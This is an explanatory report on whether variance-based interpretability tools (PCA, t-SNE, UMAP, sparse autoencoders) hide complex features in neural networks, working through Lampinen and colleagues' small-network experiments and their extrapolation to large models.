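# Do simple features hide complex ones in large neural networks? Extrapolating from small feature-learning experiments

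## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of units. For each input, every unit has a numerical activation that depends on the activations in the layer before. The rules a trained network follows emerge as training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, rather than being written by a person. The field of interpretability tries to recover these rules, often by recording activations across many inputs and looking for patterns. A layer may have thousands of units, so researchers usually first compress the recordings into a two-dimensional plot or a list of directions. The question is whether this compression preserves complex computations as faithfully as simple ones.

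Suppose a network receives a string of bits (zeros and ones) and has two outputs. The first output copies one particular bit. The second is 1 when four other bits add up to an odd number. After training, both outputs are correct on every string in a test set that wasn't used in training. We then record the values in the last layer before the outputs, project them onto two dimensions and plot one point per string. The points form two clear clusters, one for each value of the copied bit. The odd-or-even answer is barely visible. Someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the network computes nothing but the copied bit.

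That plot comes from a Google DeepMind study by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. In Appendix B.12 they extrapolated from it to models in which tens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of features contribute to predictions. They suggested that some important but complex features would quite likely be "entirely swamped by the noise of the easier features" in any typical visualisation. A swamped feature is present in the model's activity but isn't visible because other features account for so much more of that activity. This was a conjecture, as the networks in that appendix computed at most five features.

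### Feature, representation, computational role

Lampinen and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that matters for the task and can be written as a function of the input, $f(I)$. Examples are "the third bit is 1" and "the sentence is plural". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts from properties of the data, such as "is written in French". Other researchers use the word for something inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the network handles that concept.

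This report uses "feature" for a property of the input and "direction" for what an analysis finds in the activations. Checking whether an analysis has missed something requires a list of things to find that does not come from the analysis itself, and properties of the input provide one.

Features also differ in how much computation they require. A network can read a single bit directly from the input. Determining whether four bits add up to an odd number is harder, because flipping any one bit always changes the answer, and no weighted sum of the bits with a cut-off gets it right. Lampinen and colleagues call the first kind of feature easy and the second hard.

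The representation of an input, $\phi(I)$, is the pattern of activity it produces across a layer's units. If the layer has two units, the representation is a pair of numbers that one can plot as a point on a page, and a layer of a thousand units gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A set of inputs gives a cloud of points, and every method described below summarises the shape of such a cloud.

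The computational role of a feature is what its value contributes to the output once computed. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a network with two outputs, one for whether a sentence contains the word "cake" and one for whether it is grammatical. Grammaticality takes far more computation to determine, but the two features have the same role because each sets one output. If a network used one feature for ten decisions and another for only one, that difference in use could explain why more of its activity represented the first. Matching the roles removes that explanation, and any remaining difference between the two features' shares of the activity is a representation bias. Whether the roles match depends on a convention, as Lampinen and colleagues grant that one could reasonably count a feature's complexity as part of its role, depending on where one draws the line between what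 a system computes and how it does so.

### Variance explained

To say that one feature takes up more of the activity than another, one needs a measure. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, and the total variance of a layer is the sum of its units' variances. The variance explained by a feature is the share of this total that one can predict from the feature's value alone. Lampinen and colleagues fit a linear regression that takes the feature's value as its input and predicts the activation of every unit. With the mean activity subtracted first, and $W_f$ standing for the fitted weights, the measure is

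$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\text{residual variance}}{\text{total variance}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I) - W_f f(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I)\rVert^2}.$$

For a yes-or-no feature, the regression predicts the average "yes" pattern for every "yes" input and the average "no" pattern for every "no" input. The residual is the remaining variation around those two averages.

Suppose a layer has two units, and four equally common kinds of input produce these activations:

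| Easy feature | Hard feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Unit 1 has a mean of 4 and is always 3 away from it, so its variance is 9. Unit 2 has a mean of 3 and is always 1 away from it, so its variance is 1. The total variance is 10. The easy feature determines unit 1 exactly but doesn't help predict unit 2, which leaves a residual variance of 1 and an $R^2$ of $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$. The hard feature determines unit 2 exactly but doesn't help predict unit 1, which leaves a residual variance of 9 and an $R^2$ of $1 - 9/10 = 0.1$.

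Yet the layer carries both features perfectly. Unit 1 is above 4 exactly when the easy feature is 1, and unit 2 is above 3 exactly when the hard feature is 1. Shi and colleagues use an $R^2$ that runs in the opposite direction, measuring how much of a feature's variance a decoder can recover from the activations. Both features in the table score 1 on that measure. A feature can explain only 0.1 of the variance in the activations and still score 1 on the decoder's $R^2$, because the next layer can put a larger weight on a unit whose activity varies little. Variance explained also depends on scale. If unit 2 varied by 3 instead of 1, each feature would explain half the variance, but the layer would carry the same information.

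Lampinen and colleagues fit the regression on one set of inputs and score it on another, so that chance patterns do not raise the score. They also build their datasets so that the features are statistically independent, because when two features are correlated, as sentence length and number of clauses are, the same variance can count towards both.

### Three ways to flatten a cloud of points

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the cloud spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the principal components, or PCs. A PCA plot keeps only the first two or three. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) report in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that the earliest PCA plot they could find dates from 1960 and shows shell measurements of 48 turtles.

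PCA keeps the most variance of any linear projection onto a given number of dimensions, so it can discard low-variance features. In the table above, the first PC is unit 1, which has 90% of the variance. Keeping only that PC removes the hard feature completely.

How much a two-dimensional PCA plot leaves out varies widely between datasets. For a set of gene-activity measurements from mouse brain cells, after standard preprocessing, de Bodt and colleagues found that the first two PCs held 49.1% of the variance. For 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, converted by a language model into vectors of 768 numbers, the PCA plot was a blur, and the first two PCs held 6.6% of the variance.

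In the plots from the other two methods, the same paragraphs formed distinct clusters by topic, such as video games and mathematics. Both methods start from which points are near each other. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) places points on the page so that those close together in the original space stay close together, but it does little to preserve long distances. The axes of the plot have no meaning, and a different starting arrangement can produce a different picture. In the mouse-cell data, the t-SNE plot separated around a dozen families of cells but, unlike the PCA plot, did not show how the families group into larger classes.

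UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) has two stages, described in *UMAP* by McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018). It first links each point to a chosen number of nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. Then it arranges the points on the page by simulating attraction between linked points and repulsion between randomly sampled ones. The attraction is stronger than in t-SNE, so UMAP's clusters are tighter. With fewer neighbours, UMAP preserves more of the fine detail and less of the overall shape. McInnes and colleagues show that with too few neighbours it finds apparent structure in points scattered at random through a cube.

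t-SNE and UMAP don't rank directions by variance, but variance still affects their plots because it affects which points are near each other. In the table, two inputs that differ only in the easy feature lie 6 units apart, and two that differ only in the hard feature lie 2 apart. If points with the same two feature values scatter by much less than 2, they can show four separate groups where the first PC shows two. If other features or noise scatter the points by more than 2, a point's nearest neighbours no longer share its hard-feature value, and the plot no longer groups points by that feature.

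### Two meanings of "feature visualisation"

Lampinen and colleagues made their extrapolation under the heading of feature visualisation, by which they meant PCA and t-SNE plots of a layer's representations. In research on image networks, the phrase more often means an image synthesised to activate one unit or one direction as strongly as possible. A researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the chosen activation, until a recognisable texture or object part appears. Barez and colleagues trace this usage to a series of studies from 2017 onwards in the online journal *Distill*, which argued that networks contain features people can recognise.

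A plot shows many inputs in very few dimensions, so displaying one feature can leave less room for others. A synthesised image is made for a single unit or direction that somebody has already chosen, so other features cannot displace it. The 2024 claim was about plots, and it applies to synthesised images only indirectly, through the choice of units and directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Much recent work looks for those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to understand. An encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds $h$ by adding up directions from a large learned dictionary, one for each nonzero entry of $z$ and in proportion to it. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises

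$$\mathbb{E}_h\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{dec}(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right], \qquad z = \mathrm{enc}(h),$$

where the first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector, the second adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the second counts. The dictionary directions usually have a fixed length of one. Otherwise training could shrink every entry of $z$, stretch the directions to compensate, and cut the penalty without making anything sparser. The dictionary can hold far more directions than the layer has units, so an SAE has no shortage of room in the way a flat plot does. Variance still enters through the squared error: for the two-unit layer above, failing to rebuild the variation in unit 1 costs 9, and failing to rebuild that in unit 2 costs 1.

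### Why variance passes for importance

Researchers inspect activity to learn what a network computes, sometimes out of scientific curiosity and sometimes to check whether the network is safe to use. In *Representation biases*, a follow-up for neuroscientists, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that many common analyses treat the variance in activity that a signal explains as a proxy for its importance. They note that in the two-output network, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%, although the network computes both reliably.

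PCA is the clearest case. Barez and colleagues list "variance aligns with features" as the assumption behind using it to find features, and they object that much of the information of interest depends on context in a way that variance alone cannot capture. Newer methods can build the same assumption into how they measure importance. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a method for auditing which concepts a network relies on, is tested on generated images. In those tests, it defines a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that comes from changing that concept, after rescaling every unit to the same variance. The rescaling would give the two features in the table equal importance, since each has its own unit. It would help less in the 2025 paper's network, where the easy feature tends to explain more of the activity even in units that carry the hard one.

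Lampinen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the high-variance features clearly play an important role in their models, and that the bias limits what one may conclude from an analysis without making the conclusions false. Researchers who doubt a particular feature can change the activity along its direction and see whether the output changes, but they have to suspect the feature first. De Bodt and colleagues think low-dimensional plots are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses to test later, and Lampinen and colleagues observe that the hypotheses researchers test by intervention often come from looking at data in this way. If a complex feature does not show up at that stage, and nobody expects it on other grounds, nobody will run the experiment that could reveal it.

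## One easy and one hard feature in a small network

To know in advance what an analysis should find, Lampinen and colleagues chose the features themselves and trained small networks to output them.

The design grew out of Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), which trained networks with the same layer sizes on 32-bit strings. One half of each string carried an easy feature and the other half a hard one. Each network had a single output, and neither feature predicted the correct answer perfectly. The hard feature matched the answer 90% of the time, yet the networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. The hard feature was largely absent from the last hidden layer, where a decoder could recover it reliably only if the network was using it. A plot showing only the easy feature would therefore have been a roughly accurate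 picture of such a network.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks with a separate output for each feature. These networks had to compute both features, but their representations closely resembled those of networks trained on the easy feature alone. The 2024 experiment also uses two outputs and measures how much of the network's activity each feature explains.

### The task and the result

The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It has four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. The hidden units are leaky rectifiers, which pass on a positive input unchanged and multiply a negative one by 0.01. Each of the two outputs is a weighted sum of the 64 activations in the last hidden layer, converted into a probability. All measurements come from this last hidden layer, usually called the penultimate layer. A weighted sum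 of its activations with a cut-off must be enough to read off either feature, however much computation the earlier layers needed to extract that feature.

The inputs are strings of random bits, 32 bits long according to the main text of the 2024 paper and 64 according to its appendix. Either way, most of the bits are noise that affects neither output. The easy feature is the value of one bit. In the main experiments this bit appears in four input positions, so that both features occupy the same number of inputs. The gap between the features is slightly smaller when the bit appears in only one position. The hard feature is the sum of four other bits modulo 2, which is 1 when the sum is odd. Knowing any three of those four bits gives no information about the answer, so a network gains nothing by finding only some of them. Both features are 1 half the time, and neither predicts the other.

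Lampinen and colleagues trained each network on 4,096 strings for up to 500,000 steps of gradient descent, using all the strings at every step. They repeated this from ten sets of random starting weights. Even at 32 bits there are more than four billion possible strings, so a network couldn't do well on the test set by memorising the training set.

The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later. By the end of training, test accuracy was perfect and the loss was approaching zero for both features. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer, while the hard one explained only around 5%.

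That leaves a large share of the variance that neither feature explains. Much of it cannot affect the answers, because the two outputs depend on only two directions in a 64-dimensional space. Some of the unexplained variance comes from the noise bits, and some comes from other combinations of the four bits behind the hard feature, which help explain the gap.

The imbalance also exists within individual units. Lampinen and colleagues followed the units of one network and found that those carrying the most information about the hard feature at the end of training had carried the most about the easy feature early on. Most of them still varied more with the easy feature at the end. The hard feature also depended on fewer units, even in networks that had learned it first. The researchers measured this by rescaling all units to the same variance, fitting a decoder for each feature and checking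 how evenly the decoder's weights were spread across units.

### The easy feature keeps growing

The easy feature's variance kept rising long after the network got every answer about it right, and it rose fastest while accuracy on the hard feature was improving most quickly. The curves show variance relative to the total at the end of training, so the rise is a real increase in activity, not just a change in the feature's share of the total.

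The training loss explains part of the growth. If the correct answer is 1 and the weighted sum at the output is $z$, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$. This always falls as $z$ rises, so training keeps strengthening a signal that already gives the right answer. That would produce slow, steady growth, but it doesn't explain why the growth speeds up when the network learns something else.

Lampinen and colleagues describe the speed-up as "some cooperative pressure" and do not identify a mechanism. One possibility is that the network builds the hard feature in units that already respond to the easy one, so strengthening the connections into those units could amplify both signals. The unit-by-unit records are consistent with this, since the easy feature's variance grows in those units as the network learns the hard feature, but nobody has tested whether this mechanism causes the speed-up.

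Whatever the mechanism, learning the hard feature made the easy one more dominant. A plot made late in training could therefore be just as one-sided as one made early, even though the network can do more by then.

### Learning order

Networks usually learn simple features first, so the gap could come from the easy feature's head start. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the easy feature until they converged before adding the hard one, and trained others in the opposite order.

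Training the easy feature first made little difference, since the networks learn it first anyway. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy one quickly overtook it once training on it began. The easy feature's usual head start therefore explains some of the gap. A head start is also consistent with a separate finding that features that are rarely 1 in the training data explain less variance than equally difficult common ones.

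### Several ways to represent the same feature

The rest of the explanation concerns what a network has to represent before it can compute a hard feature. The simplest case is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. It is the two-bit version of the odd-or-even feature. Hermann and Lampinen show two ways a pair of hidden units can compute it. In the first, an OR unit is on if either bit is 1, an AND unit is on if both are, and the output subtracts AND from OR. In the second, each unit detects one of the two bit combinations for which XOR is 1, and the output adds the two units.

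| Input bits | XOR | OR unit | AND unit | "10" unit | "01" unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The OR and AND units respond identically to 01 and 10, while the detector units respond identically to 00 and 11. Each pair of units fails to distinguish two inputs that the other pair can tell apart, so no formula, linear or nonlinear, can convert one representation into the other. The inputs 00 and 11 are also the farthest apart in the OR/AND representation but coincide in the detector representation. Hermann and Lampinen compared the distances between inputs in the two representations and found a negative correlation, although both networks compute the same function. By contrast, all the simple ways of encoding a copied bit are the same up to a linear transformation.

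Both pairs of units also carry variance that the XOR value does not explain. Take the OR and AND units, with all four inputs equally common. Each unit has a variance of 3/16, for a total of 3/8. When XOR is 1, the activity is always (1, 0), so there is no residual. When XOR is 0, the activity is either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and each of these has a squared distance of 1/2 from their average. The residual over all four inputs is therefore 1/4, and

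$$R^2_{\text{XOR}} = 1 - \frac{1/4}{3/8} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The two input bits each explain another third of the variance. The same is true for the detector units. So even in a layer that only computes XOR, XOR explains just a third of the variance, whereas an input bit explains all of the variance in a unit that copies it.

With four bits, the share can be even smaller. A natural way to determine whether their sum is odd is to compute the sum first. Suppose four units switch on when the sum reaches 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The output can then add the first and third units and subtract the second and fourth. In that layer, whether the sum is odd explains exactly one seventh of the variance, or about 14%. The rest reflects how large the sum is, which the network uses to compute the answer.

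A network with several layers could avoid this by finishing the count early and passing on only the answer, so we can't infer from the arithmetic what a trained network does. But there is some reason to expect it to pass on more than the answer. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) found that, in networks with one hidden layer, rectifier units retain more of the structure of the raw inputs than units with tanh, another common activation function. The MLP here uses a variant of the rectifier.

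Lampinen and colleagues tested for leftovers by changing the regression. Four bits can form 16 patterns. In place of the single odd-or-even value, they gave the regression 16 yes-or-no labels, one per pattern, so that it predicted a separate average activity for each. This captures any function of those four bits, including counts, single bits and every intermediate step in any method of finding the answer. The easy feature needed no such treatment, because its value already says everything about its inputs. The researchers ran this analysis on a range of hard features, from an AND of several bits up to the odd-or-even sum, with the following overall pattern:

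| Training order | Variance explained by the hard feature's value | Variance explained by all patterns of its input bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Far less than the easy feature | Still much less than the easy feature |
| Hard feature first | Less than the easy feature, by a smaller margin | About equal, and in some cases slightly more |

The gap disappears only when both changes are made, so that the hard feature has the head start and the regression counts all the patterns of its input bits. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues make the slightly more cautious claim that the two factors together explain most of the bias. They also describe how the factors combine. In a layer with many units, a hard computation can be spread over several directions that vary in different ways, which leaves less variance for the final answer itself.

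The wider regression probably overestimates the hard feature's share of the variance. In an untrained network, the 16 patterns already explain more of the variance than the easy feature does, because random connections pass on information about the inputs. Some of that activity may remain after training without helping to compute anything. The equal shares in the last cell of the table are therefore best read as an upper limit on how much activity helps compute the hard feature.

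They would also help little when someone is looking at a plot. The 16 patterns can spread over as many as 15 independent directions, and PCA ranks directions one at a time, so a feature whose variance is split among many directions can still rank below one whose variance is all in a single direction. Lampinen and colleagues point out that neither correction would be practical for a large model. One requires retraining the model to learn its hard features first, and the other requires knowing which inputs each hard feature depends on, which would leave little need for the plot.

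### Flipping one answer at a time

A regression can show that activity varies with a feature without showing that the network uses that activity. The 5% could be a by-product, and the network could compute the hard feature somewhere the regression doesn't cover. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues directly changed the activity of one trained network.

For each feature they subtracted the average activity when the feature is 0 from the average when it is 1. This gives a difference vector,

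$$d_f = \mathbb{E}[\phi(I) \mid f(I)=1] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(I) \mid f(I)=0].$$

They then added a positive or negative multiple of $d_f$ to the penultimate layer for every test string and checked whether the outputs changed. Researchers use the same technique to steer language models.

Pushing along the easy feature's vector flipped the easy answer for every string and changed none of the hard answers. Pushing along the hard feature's vector flipped the hard answers and changed the easy ones only when the push was extremely large. The activity that the regression picks out for each feature is therefore enough to control that feature's output.

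The hard answers also flipped with a smaller push, which follows from the difference in variance. A feature that is 1 half the time explains a variance of $\lVert d_f \rVert^2/4$, so if one such feature explains ten times as much variance as another, its vector is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as long. In the two-unit example from the previous section, the vectors had lengths of 6 and 2, and the features explained 0.9 and 0.1 of the variance. A shorter vector means that the two answers are closer together in activation space, so it takes a smaller push to get from one to the other. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may make hard features less robust to disturbances.

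A direction with about a twentieth of the variance fully controlled one of the network's two outputs, so a plot that leaves out low-variance directions can miss a feature the network depends on. A feature's low share of the variance doesn't show whether the network depends on it.

The test shows that these directions are sufficient to change the answers, but not that they are the only ones involved. This limit matters more for larger models. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong push on one signal can override a weaker one that would otherwise have contributed, and so hide it. They could also calculate the hard feature's vector only because they knew which strings had an odd sum.

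### Whether "bias" is the right word

One can object to the word "bias", which suggests that the network should have represented the two features equally, because one feature takes far more work to compute and the activity reflects that. But the difference in activity also has effects. Besides the smaller push needed to flip the hard answers, Lampinen and colleagues found an effect on later learning. They trained new classifiers on the penultimate layer's activity to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one.

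The objection seems right about part of the gap. A network that finds an odd sum by counting has to represent the count somewhere, so the variance that goes to intermediate steps is a consequence of the feature itself, and it seems a stretch to call that a bias. But nothing about the finished task explains the effect of learning order. Even when networks computed the same two features equally well, each feature's share of the variance depended on which one the network had learned first.

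Theory supports the view that a task does not dictate how a network represents it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analysed two-layer linear networks and found that they can compute similar functions with different representations, and vice versa. It also found an exception that helps the objector: networks whose outputs withstand random changes to their connection weights have much less freedom and must use task-specific representations. If training tends to favour such networks, more of the pattern in their activity may serve a purpose than their outputs alone would suggest.

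In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues said they were sympathetic to the objection, but replied that the word matters less than what happens when researchers analyse the activity. Whether or not the network's representation is biased, conclusions drawn from it with PCA and similar methods will be, because those methods direct attention to only some of the features the network uses. They thereby give up any claim that the network itself has gone wrong, but the argument about plots doesn't depend on that claim, since a feature that explains 5% of the variance is just as hard to see when there is a good reason it explains so little.

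## Adding more easy features, and the extrapolation to thousands

When a network computes one easy feature and one hard one, a two-dimensional plot doesn't show the hard one, even though it has room for both. Most networks compute far more than two features. In two appendices to their 2024 paper, Lampinen and colleagues describe training the same kind of small network on up to five features at once. These results led them to the conjecture about models that use thousands.

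### One to four easy features

The networks in Appendix B.12 output one hard feature, whether the sum of four bits is odd or even, along with one to four easy features. Lampinen and colleagues plotted the first six principal components of the penultimate layer and looked for the one that separated odd sums from even sums.

| Easy features | Components occupied by easy features | Component that separates the hard feature |
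|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1–5 | 6 |

Each extra easy feature pushed the hard one back by exactly one component. Together, the easy features took up one more component than there were easy features. The researchers found it somewhat surprising that a single easy feature spread over two components when one would be enough, and they did not explain why.

A standard plot of the first two components does not show the hard feature in any of the four cases, but plotting the first six would show it.

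In a related test, Lampinen and colleagues simplified a network with one easy feature by keeping only the top few components of its penultimate layer. With two components, the network got every easy answer right, but it did no better than chance on the hard ones until the researchers kept at least four. When they deleted the top components instead, accuracy fell first on the easy answers.

t-SNE did better than PCA at first. With one easy feature, the plot showed clear clusters for both features. With four easy features there are 32 possible combinations of values, and the easy features still formed very clear clusters. The researchers had drawn odd and even sums with different marker shapes, and they judged that without those shapes most of the splits due to the hard feature would be difficult to make out. Someone exploring an unfamiliar network would have no such labels.

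### Four features of mixed difficulty

In Appendix B.6, Lampinen and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the features. They trained networks on 128 datasets, each with four features drawn at random from five types. The easiest type was a copied bit, and XOR was of middling difficulty. The more copied bits a dataset contained, the less variance the other features explained. Additional hard features raised the variance explained by simpler ones. Features of middling difficulty raised the variance explained by simpler features and lowered the variance explained by equally hard or harder ones.

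The researchers describe these effects as suppression and inflation, but some of this could be arithmetic. A new feature with a large variance lowers every other feature's share of the total even if it leaves their activity unchanged. Every network also computed exactly four features, so adding a hard feature always meant removing another. If the removed feature was easy, the remaining easy features had less competition.

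Another confound is that the training sets were small, and the networks reliably learned the hardest feature only when the other three were all easy. A feature that a network failed to learn probably takes up little of its activity, so easy features may appear inflated partly because some networks had fewer features to represent. This failure would not make easy features appear to suppress harder ones, since the networks learned the hardest feature best in the datasets with the most easy features.

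Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects in this experiment. They point to the two-feature networks as better evidence, where the easy feature's variance kept growing as the network learned the hard one.

### From five features to thousands

The extrapolation is a single sentence at the end of Appendix B.12. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Realistic models base their predictions on "tens, hundreds, or perhaps even thousands" of features.
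2. Some of those features are both complex and important to the output.
3. In such models, as in the small networks, a complex feature holds less variance than an easy one.
4. Each easy feature takes up room ahead of the complex ones, as it did when the number of easy features rose from one to four.
5. A typical visualisation shows only a few dimensions.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude from this that "it seems quite likely" that some of the complex features would be swamped. Few people would dispute that large models use many features, that some are complex, or that plots have two or three dimensions, so the argument depends on whether the variance gap and the one-component-per-feature pattern carry over to larger models.

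It is easy to read more into the conclusion than the researchers wrote. At least four different claims are in play:

| Claim about a complex feature | Position of Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| It explains less variance than an easy feature with the same role | They measured this in small networks, with some exceptions |
| It drops out of the first few components, or out of a typical plot | They observed this with up to four easy features and conjecture it for realistic models |
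| No unsupervised method can find it | They do not assert this |
| The model does not use it | They deny this |

PCA and t-SNE are both unsupervised, meaning they work without labels for the features they are meant to find. With only one easy feature, t-SNE showed the hard one clearly. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues say only that some important aspects of a system may be difficult to detect without already knowing which features the system represents.

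Ignoring variance and weighting all directions equally, an obvious remedy, would amplify a lot of noise along with the hard feature, because only two of the two-output network's 64 dimensions affect the answers.

One could also search for directions along which the points form two separate groups, even if the groups are close together. This could reveal a yes-or-no feature even if its variance is small, as long as other activity along the same direction doesn't blur the groups. Lampinen and colleagues did not try this, so their results don't show how much a better unsupervised method could recover.

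The strongest support for the claim that no method would work comes from homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The result of each step is also encrypted, so a system can use a feature that nobody without the key can read from its internal states. Lampinen and colleagues present this as an extreme case and add that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may be a clue to why trained networks tend towards simpler formats. The example shows that a system could defeat every analysis of its representations, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary networks do.

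The small network clearly uses the hard feature, since pushing its activity along that feature's direction flipped the hard answers.

### Shares of variance as features multiply

Simple arithmetic shows what the argument implies at scale. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that each easy feature has a variance of 1 and each hard feature a variance of 0.1, which is close to the tenfold gap in the two-feature network. Suppose also that every feature has its own direction, that all the directions are perpendicular and that nothing else varies. With $n$ easy features and one hard one, the hard feature's share of the variance is

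$$\frac{0.1}{n + 0.1}.$$

| Easy features | Share of the hard feature | Share of each easy feature | Share held by the first two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 100% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 24% | 49% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The hard feature's variance stays the same as easy features are added, but the total variance grows. The hard feature's share of the total therefore falls from 9% with one easy feature to 0.01% with a thousand.

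But each easy feature's share shrinks just as fast. With a hundred easy features, a plot of two components also misses at least 98% of the easy features' variance. It might not even show two easy features properly, because when a hundred directions have equal variance, the principal components are not unique and each axis may be a blend of many features.

This loss is crowding, which affects any feature, easy or hard, when a plot has fewer dimensions than there are features. Swamping affects hard features in particular, because other features hold much more of the variance. In the network with one easy feature, two dimensions would have been enough to show both features, so the missing hard feature was clearly swamped. With four easy features and a two-dimensional plot, both crowding and swamping occur.

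A two-dimensional plot of a network with a thousand easy features would leave out 998 of them even if each axis matched one feature exactly. The conjecture that such a plot would miss some important complex features is therefore almost certainly right, but the reason is nearly always the number of features rather than their complexity.

Complexity matters more when an analysis keeps many components. Suppose hard features multiply as fast as easy ones, so that a network has a hundred of each. The total variance is 110, and the hard features account for 10 of it. Their joint share is 9%, the same as with one of each, and it would still be 9% with a thousand of each. The falling share of one hard feature therefore doesn't imply that complex features as a group must account for less of the variance in large models.

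In the ranking, however, all hundred easy features still come before the first hard one. An analyst who keeps enough components to hold 90% of the variance needs 99, and those 99 contain nothing about any of the hundred hard features. The analyst misses almost only complex features, even though there is plenty of room here.

The same example suggests why t-SNE loses its early advantage. For a feature that is 1 half the time, the squared distance between its two values is four times its variance, which gives 4 for an easy feature and 0.4 for a hard one. With a hundred easy features, two random inputs differ on about fifty of them, so their squared distance is about 200, give or take 20. A difference on the hard feature adds only 0.4. Among 4,096 random inputs, an input's nearest neighbour would match it on about two-thirds of the easy features, but would match it on the hard feature not much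 more often than chance. Since t-SNE works from neighbours, it would have very little information for grouping points by the hard feature.

### Rare features

So far every feature has been 1 half the time. Most properties of real inputs are much rarer, and rarity alone reduces variance. If a yes-or-no feature is 1 for a fraction $p$ of inputs, and $d$ is the difference between its average "yes" and "no" activity, the variance it explains is

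$$p(1-p)\,\lVert d \rVert^2.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when a feature equals 1 on half the inputs and 0.09 when it equals 1 on a tenth of them. If both features have the same difference vector, the rarer one explains 64% less variance.

Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of rarity directly. They trained networks to compute two features that copied a bit and two that indicated whether a sum was odd or even. One feature of each kind had the value 1 in 50% of the data, and the other in 10%. Across 32 random starts, the networks computed all four features perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty.

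The researchers attribute this to the network learning common features earlier, because they receive more updates during training. Learning order may well contribute, but the formula predicts a large gap even if the network treats both features identically.

A rare easy feature can also explain less variance than a common hard one. In the illustration above, this would happen if the easy feature equaled 1 on fewer than about 2.6% of inputs and the hard feature equaled 1 on half of them. At one input in a thousand, the easy feature's variance would be about 0.004, a twenty-fifth of the hard feature's. A feature's low rank among the components is therefore poor evidence that it is complex. A feature that is both complex and rare would explain less variance than one that is only complex or only rare.

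### Features that are not independent

Features in the toy datasets are all statistically independent, unlike real features. Correlation can make a complex feature look more visible than it is. Suppose one easy and one hard feature have the variances used above but agree on 90% of inputs, which gives a correlation of 0.8. A regression on the hard feature's value then also captures 64% of the easy feature's variance, so the hard feature appears to explain 67% of the total variance instead of 9%. In a plot coloured by the hard feature, the clusters would seem well separated. But telling the two features apart, on the 10% of inputs where they disagree, would still depend on the low-variance direction.

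Correlated features can also share components, which weakens the idea that each new feature pushes the rest back by one. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used 10,000 features from real text, each recording whether a particular common word appears in a passage. They trained a small network to compress these values into far fewer dimensions and then rebuild them. The network represented each word as a direction, and words that often occur together had related directions. When the researchers applied PCA to the directions for the twelve months, the months formed a circle in the first two components.

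Twelve features therefore fit into one two-dimensional plot. But Prieto and colleagues picked out the months before running PCA, and a plot of all 10,000 words would have been far more crowded. Their features were also all simple, since a word is either in the passage or not. The experiment shows that correlated features can share components, but it does not show whether complex features benefit as much as easy ones.

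Frequency affected how the network stored each word. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder passed the researchers' test for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. A PCA plot is a linear projection, so it is poorly suited to showing those 4,073 words, even though none of them is complex.

### Features that share an output

In the toy networks, every feature has its own output, so a network must compute all the features to get every output right. In a classifier or a language model, many features contribute to the same prediction, and the model may not need all of them. Hermann and Lampinen's single-output networks largely dropped the hard feature, so a plot without it would have been roughly accurate.

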